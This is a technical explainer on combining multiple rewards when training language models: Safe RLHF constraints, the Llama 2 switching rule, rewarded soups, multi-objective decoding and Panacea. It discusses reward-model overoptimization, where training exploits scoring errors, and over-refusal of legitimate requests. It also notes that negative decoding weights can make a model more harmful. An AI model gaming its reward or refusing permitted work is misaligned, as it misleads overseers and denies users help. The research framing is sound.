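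The experiments used a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. A larger reward model judged the responses, and a response counted as a success if it beat the starting model's median on both scores. For comparison, the researchers tried nine weighted sums of the raw scores and reported the best. The log-sigmoid sum did better than the weighted sum, both with PPO and when the researchers picked the highest-scoring of up to 191 responses. Its lead with PPO was largest when the model had moved far from its starting point.

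This measure of success favors the method, because the log-sigmoid sum is also designed to produce responses that are good on both counts. The judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models, so it may share some of their errors. In separate tests on helpfulness, the log-sigmoid without a reference response did worse than the raw score, so developers need to include the reference response.

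### Why reward-model errors make compensation worse

Reward models learn from limited data and score some responses wrongly. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, including those scored too highly. The score then keeps rising while the quality people see levels off or falls. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) traces this overoptimization to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, where its predictions are least reliable. Gao, Schulman and Hilton demonstrated overoptimization with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains.

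Under the optimal policy, if β is 0.1 and a reward with a weight of 0.5 is one point too high for some response, the error multiplies that response's odds against a correctly scored one by e⁵, or about 148.

Adding reward models for other objectives adds errors that optimization can exploit. Suppose each model mistakenly scores one response in a thousand so high that its weighted sum beats that of any response without such an error. Choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses then yields an overrated one 63% of the time with one reward model and 86% with two, if their errors are independent. Because the inflated score offsets low scores on the other rewards, the chosen response can be bad in every other respect.

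The log-sigmoid limits part of this damage. Overrating a response at 8 instead of 3 adds less than 0.05 to its total. But if a response that deserves −3 gets 3, its total still rises by 3 points. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on raw scores too often formatted answers as lists and told people to consult a professional. The transformation made both less common.

Combining several reward models can also reduce errors if they measure the same thing. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends it for this reason. If one of four helpfulness models overrates a response by 8 points and the other three are accurate, their average is 2 points too high. A safety model can't correct a helpfulness model's errors this way because it measures something else.

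Stopping training early is harder with several rewards. *The Perfect Blend* points out that each reward model may have its own flaws, so no single stopping point suits them all. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises testing the finished system with new human judgments, adversarial prompts and safety tests instead of trusting a high score.

### The Llama 2 rule

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's developers avoided a weighted sum by switching between two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. They used the safety score when they had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit unsafe responses, or when the safety score was below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise they used the helpfulness score. They then rescaled the result to balance it with the KL penalty.

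On this scale, response A has a helpfulness score of 0.95 and a safety score of 0.27, while response B has 0.73 and 0.62. On a tagged prompt, B wins because its safety score is higher. On any other prompt, both safety scores are above the threshold, so A wins on helpfulness and its lower safety score has no effect.

The rule prevents helpfulness from compensating for a safety score below 0.15, but it doesn't always rank unsafe responses last. On an untagged prompt, a response with a safety score of 0.14 gets a combined score of 0.14, while a perfectly safe response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets only 0.05. The threshold also missed 45% of the unsafe responses on Meta's safety test, although 89% of the responses below it were unsafe.

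### Constraints and Lagrange multipliers

Another approach is to set a limit for one objective and maximize the other within it. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness, whose scores are positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. Ideally no response would have a positive cost. Because reinforcement learning can hardly guarantee that, they limit the average cost instead. Training then maximizes

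average reward − λ × (average cost − limit)

where the Lagrange multiplier λ acts as an adjustable weight on harmlessness. In *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to multimodal models, each update adds αλ times the excess cost to the logarithm of λ, where α is a learning rate. With α at 0.1 and λ at 1, an excess of 2 raises the multiplier to 1.22. The method also divides the two terms by 1 + λ, so in effect the weights sum to 1.

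A limit on the average cost still lets safe responses compensate for harmful ones. Suppose a model can either give a harmful answer, with a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, or refuse, with a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. If the average cost may not exceed 0 and there is no KL penalty, the best policy gives the harmful answer half the time. Lowering the limit to −0.8 reduces the share of harmful answers to 10%.

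Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, and ran three rounds of data collection and training. On their test prompts, many written to provoke harmful responses, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model as much more helpful. The multiplier accounts for only part of the improvement, because each round also added new human judgments and the later rounds added new attack prompts.

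A more direct test compared the method with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjustable multiplier, as judged by GPT-4.

With free randomization, the constrained solution is also optimal under some fixed λ, so it need not lie in a dent in the Pareto front. In the example above, that λ is 1.5, but the harmful answer and the refusal then tie, so the fixed weight does not determine how often the model refuses. An adjustable multiplier keeps correcting the balance between them. It also saves the developer from guessing the weight, and the best fixed value may have been between those tested.

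### Limits on how far to trust each reward

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) use constraints to guard against reward-model errors. For each reward, they look for the value beyond which further increases make the model worse, and call this value the proxy point. Training then brings every reward to its proxy point while keeping the model as close as possible to the starting model. In the most successful version, a reward's multiplier can become negative, which pushes the reward back down when it has risen too far.

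They tested this by training GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured similarity to the wording of a human reply, and the other measured whether the intent matched. Correlated rewards change each other's proxy points, and thresholds that accounted for this worked better than thresholds found for each reward separately. Raising or lowering the thresholds by 10% made the results worse. The constrained method stayed more stable than a fixed weighted sum when training lasted three times as long.

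The model was small even for 2023, and the final measure was an average of other automatic text scores, not human judgment. The method also needs some access to the true objective to find the proxy points. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the computation needed by searching for the thresholds within a single training run, but they warn that their search had few bad thresholds to avoid.

Later methods still use a constraint but enforce it differently. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several successors to Safe RLHF. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. SafeDPO solves the constrained problem with supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. The paper's own method, LARA, makes the trade-off while the model generates text, without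 changing the model's parameters. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty in place of the changing multiplier.

Some training methods from 2026 prevent a high score on one reward from offsetting a failure on another within the same response. For example, NVIDIA gives a length reward only to correct answers, and T²-GRPO uses a safety veto.

### Cross-objective interference and COVER

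Weighted sums nevertheless remain common. Lu and Jiang cite a 2025 report by the Kimi team as an example of fixed weights. They also report extreme cases of the cross-objective interference described earlier. When they used fixed weights to train a model to summarize news, its summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Faithfulness rose because short summaries have little room for errors, but coverage of the article fell from 0.241 to 0.054. On programming problems, the model's code shrank from 73 tokens to 19, and the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424.

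Their covariance law links this to compensation. If the model gives responses A and B equally often, the covariance between safety and the sum of the two rewards is −0.19. It is negative because A has the higher sum but the lower safety score. In their idealized training with a step size of 0.1, the probability of A rises from 50% to 95% in 60 steps, and average safety falls from −0.25 to −0.93. Raising the weight on safety above 4/3 makes the covariance positive, so training then makes A less likely and raises average safety.

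Their method, COVER (covariance-floor enforced reweighting), makes such adjustments automatically. At each step, it measures the covariance between each reward and the size of the training update for each response. If the running average of a reward's covariance falls below a target, COVER raises that reward's weight in proportion to the shortfall. It never lowers a weight, though raising one reduces the others' share of the total.

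The table shows the effect of the target for accuracy on math problems, averaged over three runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base. The drop is peak accuracy minus final accuracy.

| Covariance target | Final accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed weights) | 0.358 | 0.149 |
| 0.15 | 0.351 | 0.165 |
| 0.20 | 0.389 | 0.128 |
| 0.30 | 0.383 | 0.117 |
| 0.40 | 0.435 | 0.101 |

At a target of 0.40, the weight on accuracy reached 74% of the total, and conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. These results are weak evidence that the covariance itself matters, because with targets of 0.20 and above, the measured covariance never reached the target, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step. At 0.15, which the covariance could reach, there was no benefit. A schedule that steadily raises the weight on accuracy might work just as well, and the fairest test would compare COVER with such a schedule.

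On programming problems, COVER reduced the drop in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, but the responses were again less concise. On easier math problems, where accuracy and clarity improved together even without COVER, its final accuracy was 0.830, compared with 0.848 for fixed weights. COVER did not stop the summaries from collapsing. In single runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, a Lagrangian method and smooth Chebyshev scalarization both reached slightly higher accuracy than COVER (0.44 against 0.42), but their responses were three to four times as long.

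### The case for compensation

Ruling out every trade-off also causes problems. A model that declines to answer is safe but, as Dai and colleagues note, unhelpful. Meta's developers found that adding more safety data made Llama 2 refuse more legitimate requests. It wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but a much larger share of 210 prompts chosen to sound dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

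Many objectives are also minor enough that a response should be able to fail one and still rank highly. Suppose a correct but long answer scores 5 for correctness and −2 for brevity, and a mediocre one scores 0 on both. Summing the log-sigmoids of the scores gives −2.13 for the correct answer and −1.39 for the mediocre one, so the mediocre answer ranks higher. A weighted sum of the raw scores ranks the correct answer higher as long as brevity has less than 2.5 times the weight of correctness.

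Partial credit also helps a model learn. Suppose each response has a 10% chance of meeting each of two requirements, independently. In a group of 16, the chance that some response meets both is only 15%, but the chance that some response meets at least one requirement is 97%. If the reward is 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise, GRPO gets no signal from most groups, while a sum of the two rewards usually gives it something to reinforce.

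Even a constraint implies an exchange rate between helpfulness and cost. In the example with the harmful answer and the refusal, raising the limit on average cost by 0.1 lets the model give the harmful answer 5 percentage points more often, which adds 0.15 to its average helpfulness. The ratio of these changes, 1.5, equals the multiplier. A developer can therefore use the multiplier to see how much average helpfulness the model would lose under a slightly stricter limit.

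## Interpolating model parameters instead of mixing rewards

Changing the weights on a language model's rewards normally means retraining the model. A developer who wants to offer 11 balances of helpfulness and harmlessness needs 11 training runs, and another for a user who wants something in between. Some methods avoid this by training one model per reward and combining the models afterwards. Others train a single model that takes the reward weights as an input.

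### Averaging the parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, combine the trained models instead of the rewards. They make one copy of a pretrained model for each reward and train each copy on its own reward. Then they average the copies' parameters, number by number:

θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λₙθₙ

Here θᵢ stands for the parameters of the model trained on reward i, and the coefficients λᵢ are nonnegative and sum to 1. The result is one model of the original size. The simplest choice is to set the coefficients equal to the user's weights. One can also try many coefficients and keep those that score best on test prompts, without further training.

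It is not obvious that this should work, because a network's output is not linear in its parameters. Averaging networks trained from scratch usually fails. A shared pretrained start helps because the copies stay close to each other during training. Rame and colleagues rely on two working hypotheses:

- On every reward, the averaged model scores at least as well as the same average of the separate models' scores (linear mode connectivity).
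- The averaged models cover the whole Pareto front.

In symbols, the first hypothesis is that, for every reward k,

R_k(λ₁θ₁ + … + λₙθₙ) ≥ λ₁R_k(θ₁) + … + λₙR_k(θₙ)

The right-hand side is also the expected reward from choosing one of the separate models at random for each prompt, with probabilities λᵢ. So under the first hypothesis, averaging the parameters is at least as good as choosing a model at random.

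The second hypothesis is much stronger. If it holds, every user whose utility is linear in the average rewards can find an optimal model among the averaged models. The front here covers only models that the same training procedure could reach, which may not include every stochastic policy.

### When the average is exact

Suppose each reward is a quadratic function of the parameters, with its peak at θᵢ:

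Rᵢ(θ) = Rᵢ(θᵢ) − cᵢ‖θ − θᵢ‖²

The curvature cᵢ determines how fast the reward falls as the parameters move away from the peak. At the maximum of the weighted reward, the slope is zero:

w₁c₁(θ − θ₁) + … + wₙcₙ(θ − θₙ) = 0

Solving for θ gives

θ\* = (w₁c₁θ₁ + … + wₙcₙθₙ) / (w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ)

If all the curvatures are equal, they cancel, and θ\* is the average of the separate optima, weighted by the user's weights. Averaging then gives exactly the model that perfect retraining would give.

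With unequal curvatures, the coefficients have to change. Take a model with a single parameter and two equally weighted rewards, with curvatures of 1 and 4 and peaks at 0 and 1. The true optimum is

(0.5 × 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4) = 0.8

while the plain average is 0.5. If both rewards are 0 at their peaks, the weighted reward is −0.4 at the optimum and −0.625 at the average. The optimum still lies between the two trained models, so coefficients of 0.2 and 0.8 would find it. A developer who searches for good coefficients can therefore correct this error.

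With more parameters, the optimum may not lie on the line between the two models. Suppose the first reward peaks at (0, 0), with a curvature of 1 for the first parameter and 4 for the second, and the second reward peaks at (1, 1), with the curvatures swapped. At equal weights the optimum is (0.8, 0.2), where both rewards are −0.8. The best average of the two models is (0.5, 0.5), where both rewards are −1.25. The first hypothesis holds here, since the averaged model does better than choosing between the two models by coin flip, which gives an average of −2.5 on each reward. The second hypothesis fails because the averaged model is worse on both rewards than the optimum.

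Rame and colleagues prove a limit on this loss for two quadratic rewards. Suppose each trained model scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other. Averaging their parameters evenly then gives a model that scores 0.75 on both. If the two rewards' curvatures differ by at most a factor of 2 in every direction, no model can score above 0.78 on the equally weighted sum. If they differ by up to a factor of 10, the limit rises to 0.92, so averaging could lose much more. Treating the rewards as quadratic is an approximation, which is reasonable when the trained models are close together.

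### How soups compare with retraining

For their main language-model test, Rame and colleagues used PPO to train LLaMA-7B to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. They trained one model with a reward for completeness and another with a reward for factual accuracy, each scored by a reward model. They then compared averages of the two trained models' parameters with models retrained on weighted sums of the rewards, over a range of weights. They also tested image captioning, using two standard measures of overlap with human captions as rewards. In the table, hypervolume is the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better, unlike in the earlier sections.

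| Task | Rewarded soups | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Image captions | 0.140 | 0.140 |

Retraining was about 7% better on news and about 1% worse on Reddit, so two training runs came close to matching a whole series. This is only limited support for the second hypothesis, because retrained models can also fall short of the true front. In the caption test, Rame and colleagues improved the soup's front by adding a third model, retrained on equal reward weights, so averages of the original two models did not cover the whole front.

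Soups did best when the rewards were similar. For an image generator with two reward models for aesthetic quality, the soup gave a better front than retraining. Mixing 10% or 20% of the model trained on the second reward into the model trained on the first even improved the first reward. Results got worse with a reward that tended to fall as image quality rose. Rame and colleagues suggest that opposed rewards pull the models' parameters further apart and make their curvatures differ more.

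Two of the other tests provide little evidence about conflicting goals. A chatbot experiment averaged four models, but their reward models all judged the same thing, whether an answer was adequate. In a test on locating objects in pictures, the rewards measured accuracy on small, medium and large objects. An even average of the three models only recovered the performance from before the training.

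### Multiplying the models' predictions

Multi-objective decoding, the method of Shi and colleagues, combines the models' predictions instead of their parameters. It relies on the product formula mentioned earlier, which follows from the best policy under a KL penalty. For reward i alone, that policy is

πᵢ(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(rᵢ(y)/β) / Zᵢ

Raising each of these policies to the power of its weight and multiplying them gives

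π₁(y)^w₁ × … × πₙ(y)^wₙ = π_ref(y)^(w₁ + … + wₙ) × exp((w₁r₁(y) + … + wₙrₙ(y))/β) / (Z₁^w₁ × … × Zₙ^wₙ)

Because the weights sum to 1, the reference probability has an exponent of 1. The last denominator is the same for every response, so the product is proportional to the best policy for the weighted reward. Dividing the product by its sum over all responses gives that policy exactly, without using the reward models or any training.

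The three-response example from the section on language-model training shows how multiplying probabilities differs from averaging them. The responses score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), and the penalty is 1.

| Policy | First response | Second response | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first reward | 52% | 19% | 29% |
| Trained on the second reward | 19% | 52% | 29% |
| Product at equal weights, rescaled | 34% | 34% | 31% |
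| Choosing between the models by coin flip | 36% | 36% | 29% |

The product matches the optimum for equal weights, while the coin flip makes the compromise too rare.

Real models are not exactly optimal for their rewards. If each model's log-probability for every response is off by at most ε, the combined log-probability is off by at most 2ε, one ε from the weighted sum of the logarithms and one from the rescaling. These errors can accumulate over a long response. An error of 0.01 per token adds up to ε = 2 over 200 tokens, so in the worst case the combined model's probability for that response could be off by a factor of e⁴, or about 55.

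### What decoding token by token loses

There are too many possible responses to sum the product over all of them, so multi-objective decoding builds the response one token at a time, each time choosing the token that gives the text so far the highest product. This amounts to choosing the token with the highest weighted sum of the models' logits (the raw scores that they convert into probabilities).

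The shortcut can miss the best response because it doesn't look ahead. Suppose two equally weighted models both start a response with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. After A, the first model continues with C 90% of the time and D 10%, while the second does the reverse. After B, both always continue with E.

| Response | First model | Second model | Product of square roots | Optimal probability |
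|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 24% |
| A, D | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 24% |
| B, E | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 53% |

The best response starts with B, because the models disagree about what should follow A. The token-by-token method chooses A because it compares only the values at the first step, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Sampling each token from the rescaled product would not solve the problem, since it would start with A 60% of the time instead of the correct 47%.

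Shi and colleagues acknowledge that decoding this way may reduce quality. Their algorithm can keep several partial responses and compare them later, which would find the best response in this example. In their experiments, however, they used greedy decoding, which keeps only one.

### A case that averaging cannot reach

Shi and colleagues use a small network to prove that averaging parameters can fail even when every separate model is optimal. Their example has three responses, equally likely under the reference model, and three rewards. Reward i is 1 for response i and 0 for the others, and the penalty coefficient is 1. The best policy for weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3 must have logits of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, or those numbers with the same constant added to each.

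The network has two layers whose parameters multiply each other. In the model for reward i, both layers contain a 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, so response i has a logit of 1. Averaging these models multiplies that entry by λᵢ in both layers, so the merged network's logits are

(λ₁², λ₂², λ₃²)

To match the optimum, these would have to equal t, t + 1/3 and t + 2/3 for some t of at least 0. The required coefficients are smallest at t = 0, where they are 0, 0.58 and 0.82. Even these sum to 1.39 instead of 1, so no average of the three models is optimal.

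The merged model misses the optimum only slightly here. With the reward weights as interpolation coefficients, it gives the three responses probabilities of 27%, 30% and 42%, while the optimum is 23%, 32% and 45%. The example shows that merging isn't guaranteed to reach the optimum, but it doesn't show that soups lose much in practice.

A second example shows how much averaging depends on the way a network stores what it has learned. Attention layers multiply two parameter matrices together, so reversing the signs of both leaves the network's output unchanged. But averaging a matrix with its negative gives zero. Shi and colleagues reversed these signs in the last two layers of one of two T5 models trained for relevance and factual accuracy. Rewarded soups performed about as well as multi-objective decoding before the change and noticeably worse after it. Training two copies from the same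 start is unlikely to produce such a reversal, so the result is more relevant to merging unrelated models.

### The 12.8% gain

Shi and colleagues compared the two methods on a chatbot based on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. They used PPO to train separate models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. The table shows the scores of these models and of the two combinations at equal weights, with the average of the three scores in the last column.

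| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for helpfulness | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Trained for harmlessness | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Trained for humor | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| Rewarded soups | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

The reported gain of 12.8% is an increase in reward score from 0.39 to 0.44. The percentage means little because reward scores have no natural zero. If every score were one point higher, the same increase would be a gain of 3.6%.

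More surprisingly, the models trained only for harmlessness or only for humor both have a higher average than either combination, and the humor model has the highest. The KL penalty may explain this, because when three conflicting rewards are each weighted at one third, the combined reward differs less between responses, and the same penalty keeps the model closer to the reference. The reported scores leave out the penalty, so staying closer doesn't raise them.

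Across ten mixtures of the three rewards, multi-objective decoding had the higher weighted score in seven. Soups scored higher in the other three, all with a weight of at least 0.4 on helpfulness. Neither method produced a result that dominated any of the other's, so some of the differences arise because the same weights lead the two methods to different points on the front. With only two rewards at a time, multi-objective decoding had clearly better fronts. It did worse than retraining when balancing harmlessness and humor, and slightly worse than the retraining method MODPO in a safety test.

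Combining predictions instead of parameters allows the models to differ in size, as long as they divide text into the same tokens. Shi and colleagues combined a coding model with 7 billion parameters and two general models with 13 billion. The coding model alone scored 41.7 on a programming test. With 75% of the weight on the coding model, the combination scored 45.1 and was less toxic and better at mathematics than the coding model alone. With nearly equal weights, the programming score fell to 22.0, lower than any of the three models scored alone.

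The weights can also be negative, provided they sum to 1. Giving the harmlessness model a weight of −4 and the helpfulness model a weight of 5 lowered the harmlessness score from −8.26 to −14.88. Soups produced meaningless repetition at such weights. This flexibility is also a risk, because someone with access to a safety-trained model's predictions could use them to make another model more harmful.

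### One model that takes the weights as input

Panacea, the method of Zhong and colleagues, needs only one training run. It builds on low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to each parameter matrix. Panacea writes the addition as a product UΣVᵀ, where U and V are narrow matrices and Σ has nonzero entries only on its diagonal. Eight of these entries are ordinary trained numbers. The rest are the user's weights, multiplied by a trained scaling factor s. Each parameter matrix is then

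W = W₀ + shared addition + s(w₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + wₙuₙvₙᵀ)

where W₀ is the original matrix and uᵢ and vᵢ are the columns of U and V that belong to reward i.

For each batch of training data, the program draws random reward weights, inserts them into the model and updates the trainable parameters to improve the objective with those same weights. After training, a user can change the reward weights without retraining the model. The scaling factor matters because the ordinary diagonal entries were mostly between 0.00001 and 0.01, far smaller than typical reward weights. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the trained factors with fixed ones ranging from 1 to 0.00001, the Pareto fronts became much worse.

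Panacea is similar to rewarded soups. Its formula is linear in the weights, which sum to 1, so the parameters for any mixture are exactly the weighted average of the parameters for the pure settings. Unlike rewarded soups, Panacea also trains on the mixtures, so it can give up some quality at the pure settings to improve the mixtures. In the example with curvatures of 1 and 4, the best parameter is 4w/(1 + 3w) when the second reward has weight w. No straight line can match this curve exactly, but training on many values of w can find a better line than the one joining 0 and 1, the best parameters for the two individual rewards.

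The table compares the hypervolumes of the two methods when Panacea uses a weighted sum. Higher is better, and only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Objectives | Starting model | Training | Rewarded soups | Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | Llama 1 | RLHF | 517 | 915 |
| Helpful, harmless | Llama 2 | RLHF | 519 | 840 |
| Helpful, harmless | Llama 2 | DPO | 0.318 | 0.337 |
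| Helpful, harmless, concise | Llama 2 | RLHF | 13,519 | 17,097 |
| Three chat styles | Llama 3 | Supervised | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Ten chat styles | Llama 3 | Supervised | 0.01 | 0.12 |

Panacea with a weighted sum did better than soups in every row, though only slightly with DPO. With the Chebyshev function instead, it did marginally worse than soups in one DPO test (0.317 against 0.319).

Hypervolume multiplies gains across objectives, so the twelvefold difference for ten styles, which Zhong and colleagues describe as an order-of-magnitude advantage, corresponds to only about 28% per dimension. The difference for three styles corresponds to about 20%. The supervised tests measured how well the models predicted sample texts in each style, not how people judged their answers.

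On Llama 1, Panacea's front was even better than that of 11 models, each retrained for a different set of weights. Zhong and colleagues suggest that learning about one objective helped with the other. The result is another sign that retraining often fails to reach the optimum for the weights it uses.

### Costs and newer evidence

| Method | Training runs | Models to run for each response | What the models must share |
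|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | one per choice of weights | one | nothing |
| Rewarded soups | one per reward | one | architecture and starting point |
| Multi-objective decoding | one per reward | one per reward | tokens |
| Panacea | one | one | only one model |

With three rewards and weights in steps of 0.2, there are 21 possible combinations of weights. Shi and colleagues report 18 hours for training with PPO, so training a model for every combination would take 378 hours, while training one model per reward would take 54. Rewarded soups must store all the trained models if users are to change the coefficients, but only the merged model has to run. Multi-objective decoding needs every model in memory while it generates text. If the models differ only in their low-rank adapters, they can share the original parameters, which reduces memory use but not the number of predictions to compute.

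A model like Panacea is trained in a single run and has to work for all weights. According to *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), the standard approach maximizes the expected weighted reward over randomly drawn weights. A model can do well by that measure and still serve some users badly if their weights are rare or hard to satisfy. The paper proposes training on an adversarial distribution of weights instead.

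Two papers from 2025 give further reasons for caution about merging. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* warns that the merged model can do badly on every objective if the separate models differ too much. *Merge and Guide* points out that most research on merging aims to combine several models' skills in one, which works because different tasks often interfere little. Objectives such as relevance and completeness conflict more directly, since a complete answer is likely to contain something irrelevant. Success at combining skills is therefore weak evidence that merging can trace a good Pareto front.

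Models trained with low-rank additions may be harder to merge than fully trained ones. *OrthAlign* (2025), which uses a DPO-trained version of soups as a baseline, mentions a finding that such models are less well aligned with each other than fully trained ones. Rame and colleagues still got good results with low-rank additions in their LLaMA experiments, so the problem is not always serious.

Better coefficients can recover some of the loss. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (2026) searches for them with a method that uses the results so far to choose the next merge to test. On specialized versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, the method reached a higher average hypervolume than random search in 11 of 12 settings. The largest gains came in several of the searches with more coefficients, including some that gave different parts of the network their own coefficients.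 In the two-parameter example above, giving each parameter its own coefficients would reach the optimum, which is impossible when both parameters share one pair.

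## How the weights are chosen

Changing the weights takes little compute with merged models or models that take the weights as an input, but someone still has to choose them. The choice is confusing because weights can serve two purposes. They can be part of the goal, where they set how much each reward matters, or they can steer an optimizer toward a goal defined separately, as a Lagrange multiplier does when it enforces a limit on harm.

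A statement of priorities is good if people approve of the resulting model, while a steering rule is good if it brings training closer to a goal the developer fixed beforehand. If a steering rule produces a model that is better on one objective and worse on another, the rule may only have changed the trade-off, which the developer could also have done by choosing other weights.

Weights can also express uncertainty. Roijers and colleagues describe a method from 1980 that treats a problem with several objectives as if only one of them counted and it were unknown which one. Each weight is then the probability that its objective is the true one.

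### Sweeping through the weights

The simplest approach is to train a policy for each of several sets of weights and compare the results. But there are infinitely many possible weights, and Roijers and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that it is not obvious how a limited number of runs could cover them all. Optimistic linear support does this for users with linear preferences. It uses earlier results to choose the next weights and has a criterion for when to stop.

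The two-state example has four deterministic policies, with values A (4, 8.5), B (6.5, 8), C (12.5, 2) and D (10, 2.5). The method starts by putting all the weight on one objective at a time, which yields A and C. With weight w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, A scores 8.5 − 4.5w and C scores 2 + 10.5w, so they tie at w = 6.5/15, or about 0.433. The third run uses that weight and finds B. B ties with A at w = 1/6 and with C at w = 1/2, so the method tries those weights next.

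The search tests weights at which known policies tie because each policy's score is a straight line in w. If an undiscovered policy outscores the known ones at any weight, its lead is largest either at one of these ties or at w = 0 or 1, which the first two runs have already covered.

The method can also calculate the most each new run could gain. The best achievable score is the highest of many straight lines, so between two weights already solved, it can't rise above the line joining their best scores. The method is called optimistic because it tries the tie with the largest possible gain first.

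| Run | First weight | Best known score | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | none | A, with 8.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | none | C, with 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.433 | 6.55 | 10.23 | B, with 7.35 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 7.25 | 7.96 | nothing better |
| 5 | 1/6 | 7.75 | 8.06 | nothing better |

After five runs there are no ties left to check, so A, B and C form a convex coverage set. With two objectives, the method needs 2n − 1 runs to find n policies and confirm that none are missing. A developer who could accept a loss of 0.71 at any weight could have stopped after the third run. A sweep in steps of 0.1 takes 11 runs and finds the same three policies here, but it can't rule out another policy that is best only at weights between 0.1 and 0.2.

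No choice of weights selects D, so the method never finds it. The method therefore doesn't suit someone who needs a single deterministic policy and has a nonlinear utility.

The guarantee assumes that each run finds the best policy for its weights. Language-model training often doesn't, and if a run misses a better policy at a tie, the method can stop too early.

### Fitting weights to judgments

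Instead of asking people for weights, a developer can work them out from people's choices. Suppose each response has a rating for each of several attributes. In the usual model of pairwise preferences, the log-odds that people prefer response a to response b are

w · (r(a) − r(b))

and the developer looks for the weights that best predict the observed choices. For example, suppose that 62% of people prefer the response that is one point better on brevity when everything else is equal. The log-odds of 62% are about 0.5, so that is the weight on brevity. If 73% prefer a response that is one point more helpful and one point less brief, the log-odds are about 1, so the weight on helpfulness must be about 1.5. If people rate overall quality on a scale instead of comparing pairs, ordinary linear regression on the attribute ratings does the same job.

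OpenAI used a version of this in its 2024 rule-based rewards. A language model judged whether simple statements about a response were true, such as whether it contained an apology. The developers then fitted weights for these judgments so that the total reward would rank example responses in the order their safety rules required.

Fitted weights depend on who made the judgments and which responses they saw. If every response in the data is as accurate as it is helpful, a weight of 1.5 on helpfulness and 0 on accuracy predicts the choices exactly as well as 0.75 on each. But the first pair doesn't reward accuracy, so a model trained with it can become inaccurate once it finds responses that seem helpful without being accurate.

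### Weights that depend on the prompt

A question about medication and a request for a limerick probably call for different priorities. ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, scores 19 attributes and uses a small gating network to set their weights based on the prompt. The gating network is trained on pairwise preferences.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, also train a small network to set the weights for each prompt, but they get its training targets in another way. They take the response that people preferred, score it with every reward model, and turn the scores into weights with the softmax function:

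weight on reward k = exp(r_k/τ) / Σⱼ exp(r_j/τ)

where τ controls how strongly the largest score dominates. The reasoning is that a preferred response reflects a good balance between the objectives.

But a high score on an attribute doesn't mean the attribute affected people's choice. Suppose both responses to a prompt score 3 on politeness, while the preferred one scores 1 on accuracy and the rejected one scores −1. People must have chosen on accuracy, but with τ at 1 the formula puts 88% of the weight on politeness. Regression on the score differences would give politeness no credit for this choice. Adding the same constant to all of one reward model's scores also changes the softmax weights, even though it doesn't change how that model ranks responses.

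Liu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B with reward models for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Compared with equal weights, prompt-dependent weights raised the length-corrected win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 44.83% to 50.35%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, from 44.2% to 63.5%. But equal weights were a weak baseline, since the model trained with them did worse on Arena-Hard than the model with only supervised training, which scored 48.5%. A stricter test would compare against fixed weights equal to the network's average output, to show whether the gain comes from adapting to the prompt or from a better overall balance.

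The paper also presents a theorem meant to show that adaptive weights are better than fixed ones. As printed, the theorem gives a lower bound on how far each method falls short of the ideal. Such a bound can show that fixed weights fall short, but not that adaptive weights fall short by less.

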